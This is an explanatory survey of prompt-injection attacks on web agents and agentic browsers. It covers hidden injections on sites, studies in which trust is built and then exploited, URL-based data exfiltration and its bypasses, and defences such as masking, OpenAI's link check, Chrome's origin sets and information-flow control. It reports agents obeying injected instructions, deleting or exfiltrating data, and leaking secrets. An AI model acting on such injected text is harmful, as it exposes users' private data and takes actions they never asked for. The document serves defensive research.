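Someone who inspected a site before approving it would miss most of the injections the group found, because about 87% were invisible to human visitors. They were either in parts of a page that browsers don't display or hidden by tricks such as matching the text colour to the background. Popularity is a somewhat better guide. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains, and most common on domains ranked between 100,000 and one million. But job boards and shopping sites, where outsiders write much of the text, had elevated rates even near the top of the ranking.

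Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. This sample included only pages that still had an injection, so the figure doesn't show that sites rarely remove them. Roughly a third of the injections embedded in ordinary page elements were gone when checked again about three months later.

Noticing an injection didn't always protect a model. In six trials, a model warned about the instruction and obeyed it anyway.

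### How much a source's name counts

Even without an injection, an agent has to decide which source to believe when a review contradicts the supplier's price list. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of real web passages that answered a contentious question in opposite ways, and counted how often each passage prevailed. Relevance to the question mattered far more than scientific references or a neutral tone. But the models did not see the passages' web addresses, so the study tested the text and not the site's reputation. The models are also long out of date.

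Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how a source affects which of two conflicting facts a model favours. They took fictional people, buildings and companies from an existing dataset, changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, and attributed each fact to an invented source. Because everything was fictional, the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. The 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download) generally favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

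Repetition alone reversed this preference. Showing a social media user's table twice moved the models' answers by about 30 percentage points on average, enough to make all of them prefer it to the government's, although the second copy added no evidence. Attributing the two copies to different users moved the answers only slightly more, by about 34 points. Naming both users above a single copy moved them by only about 6 points, and the models again preferred the government's version. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed. For the same reason, an agent that finds an old price copied across several resellers' sites could prefer it to the supplier's current one.

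Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% in one small model and preserved at least 72.5% of its original preferences. These models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so an agent that can reason and search may do better.

Models also have preferences among real organisations. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that these preferences are strong in large models, similar across models and dependent on the subject. When the content was the same, models favoured a leading language-research conference for papers on language and a leading vision conference for papers on vision. Such preferences are sensible as a rough guide, but a company that lets an agent choose among approved sites also leaves some of its choice of suppliers to preferences that nobody at the company wrote down.

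Knowing which source is better and acting on it are different abilities. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, A and B, along with a record of how often each had been right. In separate requests, they asked which source had the better record and which report the model supported. They then swapped the records and measured

Δ = Pr(supports B | B has the better record) − Pr(supports B | A has the better record).

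A model that always follows the better record scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the records scores zero. The group also tested whether models gave more weight to reports based on independent evidence. Results for six of the models were:

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
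| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but Qwen3.8-27B didn't use this when choosing which to believe. A high score isn't necessarily ideal, because a source with a good record is sometimes wrong, and these cases had no set correct answer. The differences are still a problem for anyone who builds an agent, because replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-6 Sol would change which source the agent believes, even with the same allowlist and instructions. When a trusted record settled the question, all six models were right at least 96% of the time. An agent may therefore do better to look up the supplier's price list than to weigh several accounts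 of it.

The way a source presents its claim can also outweigh what the claim says. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, put a dissenting estimate into a workplace discussion and varied the evidence behind it. One version reported a customer retention rate from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a rate near 75%, the interval should be about

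2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 points wide. Asked to review this claim by itself, all six models nearly always spotted the impossible interval. In the discussion, impossible statistics gave the source about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did, averaged across three subjects. The Claude models questioned the interval in only 15% to 29% of the retention cases, and often relied on the source even then.

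The models failed partly because they lacked the ability to spot the problem. They rarely recognised the impossible figure in the marketing case even when they saw it alone. Pradhan and Goley also tried telling the models exactly which statistical checks to make, and concluded that this made them generally suspicious rather than better at judging evidence. Their figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are more encouraging, because the model became too suspicious of valid statistics but did distinguish them from impossible ones. On a scale where 1 means adopting the source's estimate and 0 means following everyone else, the checklist reduced the influence of impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28, and that of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50.

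### Developers' rules and prompts that rank sources

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to treat instructions in retrieved text as information by default, even on a reputable site. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, someone who has authority can delegate some of it to such text. For example, the manager could tell the agent to follow the steps on the supplier's returns page. Anthropic's constitution also asks the model to judge how reliable a source is, for instance by trusting an established programming tool more than a low-quality website.

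Under these rules, the agent has no more reason to obey an instruction on a government site than one in a Reddit comment. The government's reputation should affect only whether the agent believes what the site says. But a stranger can also cause harm by posting a false statement that contains no instruction, and the default on instructions does little to prevent that.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this problem in *Beyond Instruction Override*. They count planted text as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to make, whether or not it looks like an instruction. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a marketplace dispute and base the refund on the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer claims in the evidence that the authorised total is $1,074.99. The same sentence would not count as an injection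 if the user had asked only what the buyer claimed, because the buyer is the right source for that.

The benchmark has 90 cases, set in an office, a software project and a marketplace. Each of five models faced 1,433 attacks. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time, even though every request either settled the disputed decision or named the source that settled it. The group added a ranking of sources to the agent's standing instructions. A generic ranking, with system settings first, the user next and tool outputs last, reduced the success rate to 12.8%. Rankings written for each setting, which explained, for example, that platform records outrank claims by buyers and sellers, reduced it to 8.9%.

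The prompts did not make the agents less useful. Without attacks, the models completed 95.3% of tasks with no defence and 99.3% with the specific ranking. The benefit varied by model. The attack success rate fell from 11.1% to 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 23.2% to 17.1% for DeepSeek V3.1.

The group warns that these results may be too favourable, because the prompts state the same principles they used to build the cases. A company would have to write its own ranking without knowing what an attacker will dispute. A ranking also works only if the agent can tell who wrote each passage. The domain doesn't show this when the supplier's prices and a customer's review are on the same page.

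Another defence, a filter that removed suspicious text, reduced attack success to 6.6% with almost no loss of usefulness. It stopped most planted instructions but missed many false statements, which still succeeded 12.1% of the time. CaMeL, a system that tracks where each value came from and restricts how the agent may use it, reduced attack success to 1.3%, but with the policies the group wrote for it, agents completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks.

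### Help first, then a harmful request

A site can also earn an agent's trust during a task. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Con on the Web*, tested whether correct advice from a site makes an agent more likely to follow a harmful request from it later. They built 56 simulated company systems, combining eight kinds of work with seven kinds of harm, such as deleting data or sending it outside the company. The site first presented up to five pieces of advice that the agent could check, then a request that went beyond the user's task. The agent could always finish its work without complying.

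After five pieces of genuine advice, the attack succeeded against OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 in 85.7% of the systems, up from 25.0% without any earlier help. For ZCode, the rate rose from 37.5% to 67.9%. The average across three coding agents, including these two, was 71.4% after five pieces of advice. Two older kinds of attack also worked better after genuine help, though the increase for Codex was much smaller.

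These rates are high partly because each system got up to two attempts and a single success counted. The paper's breakdown by type of harm also contradicts itself, so its overall rates are safer to rely on. Xu and colleagues say they can't show whether the agents trust as people do. An agent that has just followed five steps might instead treat the next request as step six, without any change in how it regards the site. Either way, checking the site's earlier advice shows only that the site was right about those facts, not that it may direct the agent to delete a file.

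The group's remedy applies this distinction to sensitive actions. Before taking one, the agent must confirm that the user or a company rule asked for it, that there is no safer way to finish the task, and that the company's permission table allows it. In the test, no attack succeeded against Codex or ZCode with this rule in place, and both completed every task. But the rule is written into the prompt, so it works only if the model follows it. The test was also unusually favorable to the rule, because the group had given every task a safe alternative. In a real company, a sensitive action may be the only way to finish a task, and somebody has to keep the permission table accurate.

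### Hiding the strangers' part of a page

An agent can't obey text that it never reads. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to web pages that mix the site owner's text with text from strangers. The owner labels the parts that strangers can influence, such as reviews, comments and advertisements. Before the agent sees the page, software replaces each labeled part with a placeholder, such as "review 3". The agent still sees the menus, the buttons and the owner's text.

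If the agent needs something from a hidden review, it asks a second model, which has no tools. The second model reads the review, but the software accepts only a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list that the agent supplied. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice among ten options carries about 3.3 bits, so a sentence of instructions in the review can't reach the agent. This holds even if an attacker completely controls the second model.

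It doesn't guarantee that the answers are true. A planted review could make the second model answer "yes" when it should answer "no". The software limits the effect by having the second model read each review separately. If an attacker controls *m* of *n* reviews, the agent's figure for the share of positive reviews can be wrong by at most *m*/*n*, which is one percentage point if the attacker controls one review in a hundred. The danger is greater when the agent has to pick a single item. In their own tests, Nikolić and colleagues found that false answers could lead the agent to choose the wrong project or add the wrong person to one. They suggest checking all the candidates and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering.

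On ten purpose-built websites with 100 tasks, three current agents did about as well with masking as without it, though a task typically cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the pages had less clutter. On GitLab, a real platform for software projects, agents still completed most of 41 kinds of task. They failed when they needed a stranger's actual words, such as a contributor's name. The group solved this by letting the second model return text after the user had read and approved it. The purchasing manager's agent would probably need this approval to answer the supplier's email, and the manager might approve the text without reading it.

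In a separate test with 12 attack goals on GitLab, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with masking. When the group deliberately left one harmful element unmasked, the rate rose to 6%, so a single labelling mistake removed most of masking's advantage over the warning.

Few sites have such labels yet, so the group tried having a model infer them from a page's structure, after removing all the text so that nothing written on the page could influence it. The model found every group of untrusted elements on Reddit, but missed 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Automatic labels may be useful, but the guarantee requires every label to be right.

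Masking also relies on the site's owner being honest. Site operators placed most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, and masking would not hide those unless the operators labelled their own text as untrusted. Honesty is a more reasonable assumption for large, established sites, where injections were less common. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using masking on a list of trusted domains and ordinary filters elsewhere. This list would be another allowlist, but approving a domain would mean trusting its owner to identify the text strangers wrote, without trusting the strangers.

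## OpenAI's link check: approving exact addresses instead of domains

OpenAI's link check limits which web addresses an agent may open, whereas masking limits what it reads. It is designed on the assumption that some injections will get past every earlier defence. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026), a post by Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell, describes how ChatGPT uses the check. Software looks up the exact address in a record of public addresses, regardless of the site's reputation. Weichselbaum and colleagues had proposed a similar change for scripts, approving each script instead of its host.

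### Two reasons against a list of trusted sites

OpenAI accepts that it helps to let agents open links only to well-known sites, but gives two reasons for not relying on this. A trusted site may redirect the agent to an attacker's site. People also use far more of the web than a list can cover, so a strict list would show them so many false alarms that they would click through the warnings without thinking.

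Checking every hop could answer most of the first objection. The second is harder, because a longer list produces fewer warnings but includes more approved sites that somebody could misuse. The second objection also applies, to some extent, to the check OpenAI built instead.

### From the crawler to the warning

The check has four steps:

1. A crawler, which is a program that visits public pages and records the addresses it finds, builds an index of the web. It works much like a search engine's crawler and has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
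2. When an agent is about to load an address by itself, software looks for that address in the index.
3. If the index contains it, the agent may load it without asking.
4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning. The warning explains that nobody has verified the link and that it may contain information from the conversation.

Suppose the purchasing manager's agent tries to open two pages on the supplier's site. The first, supplier.example/prices, is the public price list. The crawler recorded this address last month, so the agent opens it. The second, supplier.example/orders/48213, shows the status of the manager's own order. The crawler has no record of this address, so the agent has to stop.

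The warning is a false alarm here, because the supplier issued the order number and already knows it. But an injection might have put the highest price the manager would accept in the same place, and the software can't tell the two apart. A list of domains would have allowed both addresses.

Approving exact addresses also deals with open redirects. Anyone who changes the destination in such a link creates a new address, which probably isn't in the index. Even if the crawler has already recorded the altered link, that link was written without anything from the manager's conversation, so it can't carry the manager's data to the new site. The same reasoning suggests that the check would have stopped SearchLeak, in which Copilot put text from the victim's mailbox into a new address on Bing.

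### Why earlier publication is evidence

OpenAI's argument depends on the crawler having no access to users' conversations. If the crawler found an address, nobody needed a user's conversation to write it. The match must also be exact, since even one added character could carry information from the conversation.

OpenAI claims only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain the user's private data. Some public addresses do give access to secrets. Mustafa, Rautenstrauch and colleagues spent three weeks collecting links from the public feeds of six services that scan web addresses for threats. According to CISPA, a German research centre for information security, they analysed more than two million addresses and found over 4,000 that opened sensitive material, such as visa documents and bookings. Their software was right about 97% of the cases it flagged.

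That is about 0.2% of the addresses. The share in OpenAI's index could be quite different, because people often submit links to these scanners from their own email. The finding also weakens OpenAI's argument less than it might seem to, because an agent that loads such an address sends the site's operator a link that was already public. The link is a serious problem for the person whose visa document it opens, but the agent didn't cause that problem.

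The absence of an address from the index is much weaker evidence of danger. Imagine that agents try to open 100,000 addresses, of which 100 contain private data, and that the index holds 80% of the harmless ones and none of the others. These numbers are made up, but they show the difficulty. The agents would open 79,920 addresses automatically and stop at 20,080. The share of those stops that prevented a leak would be

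100 / (100 + 19,980) ≈ 0.005,

or about one in 200. If every stop produced a warning, users would soon learn to ignore them, which was OpenAI's complaint about lists of domains.

OpenAI can avoid some of these warnings by sending the agent to another source. That works for a news story that several sites carry, but the manager's order has only one status page. More informative warnings could also help. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (Shadwell and Spânu, 11 March 2026) says that ChatGPT may show the user the information it would transmit and ask for confirmation. A manager can judge whether to send an order number much more easily than whether a website is safe. Neither post gives the number of warnings or the proportion of users who click past them.

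### What the guarantee covers

OpenAI limits its guarantee to preventing an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. The guarantee covers only quiet leaks, because a user who accepts the warning can still send the data. OpenAI also states that the check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy, free of harmful instructions or safe in every other respect.

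Of the four questions, the check covers only confidentiality, and only for data in an address. The supplier's public price list would pass even if the prices were wrong or a customer's review contained an injection. If that injection caused the agent to put the manager's highest price in an email, checking the price list's address would not have prevented the leak.

The March post calls the safeguard Safe Url and says it also covers pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, which compiles reports from many sources. OpenAI says there that Safe Url is meant to detect when information from the conversation would reach a third party. The March post refers readers to the January post for details, but the test in that post is slightly different. It checks whether an address is in a public index, and a new address may be missing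 from the index even if it contains nothing from the conversation. OpenAI probably uses the index because software can't directly determine whether an address contains information from the conversation.

OpenAI uses a safeguard outside the model because attackers sometimes succeed in persuading the model. In 2025, outside researchers reported an injection that posed as a routine email about restructuring and told the assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system. In testing, it worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI doubts that filters can catch such messages, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares the agent to a customer service worker. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the employer provides training but also caps the refunds the worker can give.

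An outside experiment, reported in *The Framing Gap* (2026), supports the case for a limit that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The experiment tested whether rewording a request could make models disclose a secret. A confidentiality rule in the model's instructions reduced leaks from 31.9% to zero when it forbade disclosure in any form. When the rule named specific behaviours without that general clause, 48.8% of attempts succeeded.

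The same study found no leaks in 48 valid trials on ChatGPT, although the model leaked in up to 100% of trials when the researchers used it through the API, the interface for developers. If the 48 trials were independent and equally likely to leak, the true rate could still be about 6%, since

(1 − 0.06)⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05.

The researchers couldn't inspect the product's internals and don't attribute the difference to any particular safeguard. The link check may have contributed, but ChatGPT's instructions or other controls may have too.

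### Rehberger's reports, 2023 to 2026

Johann Rehberger, who also reported the file-upload weakness in Claude, told OpenAI in April 2023 that ChatGPT could leak a conversation through an image's address. By his account in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red, OpenAI showed little interest in fixing it. He reported the same flaw in Bing Chat to Microsoft, which responded in May 2023 with a Content Security Policy.

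OpenAI introduced its first safeguard that December. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* explains that ChatGPT's web version began sending an image's address to an OpenAI server for approval before displaying the image. The iPhone app still lacked this protection. OpenAI didn't disclose its approval criteria, whereas anyone can inspect a website's CSP. Rehberger guessed that OpenAI might be looking addresses up in Bing's index. OpenAI later adopted a similar design using its own index.

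The early version also approved some whole domains. In October 2024 Rehberger reported several ways to bypass the check, and at least one still worked when he published Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* in 2025. ChatGPT would send data to a Microsoft cloud storage domain where anyone could open an account and read the log of incoming requests. The possible harm had grown by then because ChatGPT had started including material from earlier chats in its prompt. Rehberger asked OpenAI to publish the approved domains and let business customers choose their own.

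Around August 2025, more than two years after his first report, OpenAI closed the routes he had demonstrated. This episode may be a better argument for approving exact addresses than the redirects in OpenAI's post, because the data went straight to an approved domain.

OpenAI described the new design in a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Rehberger welcomed its openness and called the design "a significant improvement", though not a complete solution. He and OpenAI both acknowledge that an agent's choice among permitted addresses can still leak some information. Rehberger also describes an exception on Embrace The Red for addresses that users type themselves. As he understands it, ChatGPT treats these as safe for that chat.

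His last concern is that an OpenAI developer who builds a new feature may not know about the check, or may not connect the feature to it, so the feature's requests would go unchecked. This is a reasonable worry, since OpenAI had earlier left the safeguard out of its macOS and iOS apps.

### Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, a stricter option for people who handle sensitive data. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that the mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. Willison (2026), who thought the mode looked very good, reports that by 5 June it was reaching personal accounts, including free ones.

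For browsing, this protects data better than the link check because outside servers receive no requests that could carry it. But the manager might get last week's prices. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that results may be out of date or unavailable. The mode also turns off Deep Research and the agent feature, but it doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A stored page can still contain an injection that distorts the answer, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that no data will escape.

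Connected apps are one remaining risk. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps the agent may use. OpenAI advises them not to let the agent write to any app, even a trusted one, unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. The Cowork case illustrates why this is better than approving an app based on who made it.

### Anthropic's check on where an address came from

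Anthropic's fetch tool for developers who build on Claude has a comparable rule, but it doesn't use a public index. It opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in the user's messages, in results from the developer's own tools, or in earlier web searches or fetches. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* explains that this is meant to prevent Claude from composing an address out of private data. The tool also rejects any address longer than 250 characters.

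The two designs treat some ordinary links differently:

| Address | ChatGPT's link check | Claude's fetch tool for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Public page from a web search | Opens if the index contains it | Opens |
| Private order page, in an email returned by the developer's tool | Warns or looks elsewhere | Opens by default |
| Public page the model remembers but nobody has mentioned | Opens if the index contains it | Refuses |
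| New address the model wrote using private data | Warns or looks elsewhere | Refuses |

Anthropic's rule suits the purchasing manager better when the supplier emails a link to an order, but it also gives strangers more influence, because whoever writes the email can supply the address. The tool therefore also refuses an address that seems to contain a password or access key unless the user or developer supplied that credential, according to the Chinese edition of Anthropic's documentation (*Web fetch 工具*, as of November 2026).

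Developers can also exclude particular sources. This matters if one of their tools repeats text Claude wrote, because an address Claude made up would then count as a tool result. Excluding such a tool is easy, but the developer has to realise that it repeats Claude's text.

The list of permitted sources was too broad from the start. When the tool was released in September 2025, Willison (2025) was disappointed that it accepted addresses from sources other than the user. In July 2026, Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had got Claude's chat product to reveal a user's name, home city and employer despite the restriction. Anthropic responded by stopping the chat product from following links on pages it had fetched. According to the November developer documentation, the tool still accepts addresses from earlier fetches by default, so developers who want the stricter rule have to switch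 that source off.

The older English documentation warns of "residual risk" and recommends using the tool only in trusted settings or with non-sensitive data. To developers worried about leaks, Anthropic suggests turning the tool off, limiting the number of fetches or restricting it to domains known to be safe. A list of domains can therefore be useful alongside a check on exact addresses. If the manager's company used both, the domain list would block an injected link to an unknown site, and the address check would block a newly composed address on the supplier's site.

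## Chrome's per-task site limits and an independent test of agentic browsers

An agent that works inside a browser can leak data without opening a suspicious link, because it can read something on one site and type it into a form on another. The purchasing manager may be logged in to webmail, the company's bank and the supplier's site at once. Since 1995, browsers have enforced a rule that stops ordinary websites from reading each other's pages, but an agent can move data between those sites without breaking it.

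### The same-origin policy

Under the same-origin policy, a script on one page can read another page's data only if the two share an origin, meaning the same scheme, host and port. A script on http://www.example.com can read other pages at that origin, but not pages on the https version of the site, on example.com without the "www", or on the same host at port 8080.

The policy also applies when one page displays another inside a frame, as many sites do with advertisements. The reader sees a single page, but the advertisement's scripts can't read the text around it. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the university's news service that she had to be careful about which sites to visit in the 1990s. She said people can now open almost any site safely, and she credited three decades of work on browser security.

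The same-origin policy doesn't stop people from copying a number from one page and pasting it into another, since they have chosen to do so. An agent moves data in much the same way, by reading the first page, keeping the text in its history and typing some of it into the second. No script has crossed between the sites, so the browser has nothing to block. If the second page contains a prompt injection, its author may be able to obtain anything in the agent's history. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

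Data can also cross between sites without an attacker. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser, on pages that contained a frame from another site. When asked to summarise the whole page in a text box on that page, the browser's agent copied the framed site's data into the box every time. The agent arguably followed its instructions, but a user who doesn't notice the frame hasn't decided to share its contents. When the agent visited two harmless pages one after the other, no data crossed between them.

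Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. A strict version would stop the manager's agent from copying an order number from the supplier's site into an email, which is the kind of work people want an agent for. Google has tried to let agents work across sites only where a task requires it.

### Google's Agent Origin Sets

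*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. Data can therefore move from any origin in either set, but only to a read-writable one.

Suppose the manager asks the agent to compare the supplier's prices with a published steel index and email the supplier about the difference. The index and the price page could be read-only, but the webmail site would have to be writable. The agent could put a figure from the index into the email, but it couldn't post on the index's site or open the company's banking site.

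The planning model can propose an origin, but a separate gating function decides whether the task needs it. Google keeps untrusted page content away from this function, so an injection can't reach it directly. The injection could still cause the planning model to propose a bad origin, which the gating function would then have to reject as irrelevant. Chrome makes a similar check when the agent tries to visit a new origin or a page sends it to one. Chrome also requires any address the model composed itself to be a known public address, much as OpenAI's link check does.

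The browser is supposed to withhold everything outside the readable set from the model. For example, an injection in an advertisement framed from an unrelated site would have no effect because the advertisement would never reach the model.

Another model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with what the user asked for and can veto it. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content. Chrome also prompts the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message.

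These extra checks matter because the origin sets restrict which sites an agent uses, not what it does there. One of the manager's emails could contain an injected instruction to forward another email to a stranger. The agent would read and write on one approved origin, so only the critic, the confirmation or the model's own caution could stop the forwarding.

The gating function can also make mistakes, and Google has published no error rate for it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome judges relevance or how well that judgment withstands malicious input. Parker acknowledges that it is hard to get the balance right before seeing how people use the feature.

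Google's first version tracked only the writable set. It limited where the agent could act, but didn't yet include the design's read-only set to limit what the agent could see. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) repeated that Chrome restricts agents to origins relevant to the task, but didn't mention the read-only set. There seems to be no public statement that Google has added it.

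### Seven browsers in early 2026

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. Google launched auto browse, the feature that lets Gemini act on web pages in Chrome, on 28 January, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). The researchers tested OpenAI's Atlas both with and without its agent mode, so their results cover eight configurations:

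| Product | Read frames from other sites | Typed into a page when the user asked |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, with auto browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only after switching to agent mode |
| Brave Leo | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No |
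| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |

An agent that can read frames from other sites and also type can carry data between sites. The researchers demonstrated a complete theft of test data on Atlas in agent mode. In one version, a page obtained the contents of a frame from another site, and in the other, the frame obtained the contents of the surrounding page. The second is more worrying in practice because advertisements often appear in frames, while few sites now let other sites display their private pages in a frame.

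Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for such a theft, but the researchers didn't complete one because the agents refused the simple instructions on the test pages. In at least some cases, the model's training rather than the browser prevented the theft, so a more persuasive injection might have worked.

Claude for Chrome could also run its own scripts on a page, including inside frames from other sites, because Anthropic built it as a browser extension. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in agent mode could both read text typed into a password box, even though the screen showed only dots.

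The safer products did less. Firefox gave its model the text of a page only when the user clicked a button to summarise the page, and left out frames. Edge also ignored frames, but it was the only product whose agent freely read tabs from different sites.

The researchers tested one version of each product by hand, and couldn't always tell whether an agent was unable to do something or had declined to do it. A "no" in the table may therefore be less secure than it looks. Microsoft partly funded the work through gifts, and its Edge browser was among the more restricted products. But the researchers published their test pages, so others can check the results.

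All the companies had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. The paper lists Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity as not replying, but the University of Washington later reported that Perplexity had also declined the report. The researchers' project page lists Firefox as both declining and never replying, probably by mistake.

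OpenAI's objection had some merit, because the researchers had tested whether agents would obey a page by asking them to do what the page instructed, which few users would do. Wang and colleagues later tested Atlas and Comet with ordinary requests. The agent first handled private information on one imitation website, then visited another that contained an injection. According to their table, Atlas running GPT-5.5 wrote the exact private data into the second site in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet running Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92 of 150. The team tried each pairing of sites only three times, but the totals are high enough to answer OpenAI's objection.

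In the paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On their project page, updated in April, they instead advise caution and single out Claude for Chrome. Kohlbrenner told the university's news service, "Browser agents aren't ready for the public."

### What has changed since the tests

OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas, the browser in the full demonstration. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working, and directed users to a ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The Next Web (2026) reports that the app has its own browser, which can log in to accounts, and that agents can also use a separate browser on OpenAI's servers.

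The separate browser could be safer if the user never signs in to anything there, because the agent would have no private pages to read if it followed an injected instruction. With the desktop browser, the agent could again reach both the manager's webmail and a stranger's page. The seven-browser study does not seem to have been repeated with these replacements, so its result for Atlas does not show whether they are safe.

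CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that Zenity Labs, part of a security company, demonstrated at an August conference ways to hijack the agents in Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Edge. Edge's inclusion is surprising because its agent couldn't act on pages in February. Microsoft may have added abilities since then, or Zenity may have found a route that the earlier tests didn't cover.

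Kanchwala reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that by October 2026 Google had extended auto browse to paying subscribers in India on computers and Android phones. Users there must approve sensitive actions, and Google warns them about prompt injection.

### Labels that follow the data

Origin sets treat everything on a site alike, although a page can have several authors. Information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning formalised in 1976, instead labels each piece of data with whether it came from a trusted source and who may read it. Software outside the model carries the label along whenever the agent copies, summarises or combines the data, and checks it before the agent acts. The label can preserve the data's provenance, which is lost when one agent passes another a plain summary.

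When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result gets the stricter label:

trusted(x, y) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)
readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets". A result is therefore untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result.

Suppose the manager asks the agent to email the supplier a summary of the new prices and ask when they take effect. The company has given the agent an email tool with two rules. The recipient's address must come from trusted data, and the recipient must be allowed to read everything in the message. The relevant data has these labels:

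| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's address in the company's records | Yes | Manager and supplier |
| Text of the price page | No | Anyone |
| Highest price the manager would accept | Yes | Manager only |

The agent takes the address from the records and puts a summary of the page in the message. The summary is untrusted, but the rules allow untrusted text in the message and the supplier may read it, so the email is sent.

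Suppose the page contains an instruction to send all replies to a different address. If the agent copies that address into the recipient field, the field becomes untrusted, and the software blocks the email or asks the manager. The software still allows text from the page in the body of the email. The second rule protects the manager's highest price. If the agent includes that price in the message, only the manager may read the whole message, so the software won't send it to the supplier.

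Tracking what influenced the model is difficult because, once it has read the page, it could type the false address without visibly copying it. The software must therefore treat everything the model writes afterwards as possibly influenced by the page, even an address it took correctly from the records. To avoid this, designers often use a form of masking in which a second model writes the summary and the main model chooses the address without seeing the page or the summary.

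### CELLMATE: limits on web requests

A browser agent usually acts through clicks and keystrokes, rather than through an email tool with separate fields for the recipient and message. The same click can open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by checking the requests that the browser sends to a website. Placing an order produces a recognisable request however the agent reaches the checkout button.

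Each site's developers, or another trusted party, write a set of possible permissions and a map from requests to actions such as "view cart" or "place order". At the start of a task, a language model selects the permissions that the user's request needs, without seeing any web page, and the user confirms them. The browser extension then enforces those permissions until the user changes them.

The permissions can be fairly precise. The supplier's site could offer a permission that allows orders up to a chosen amount. A $50 limit per order wouldn't stop an agent from placing two $49 orders, so the software can also count orders and allow only one.

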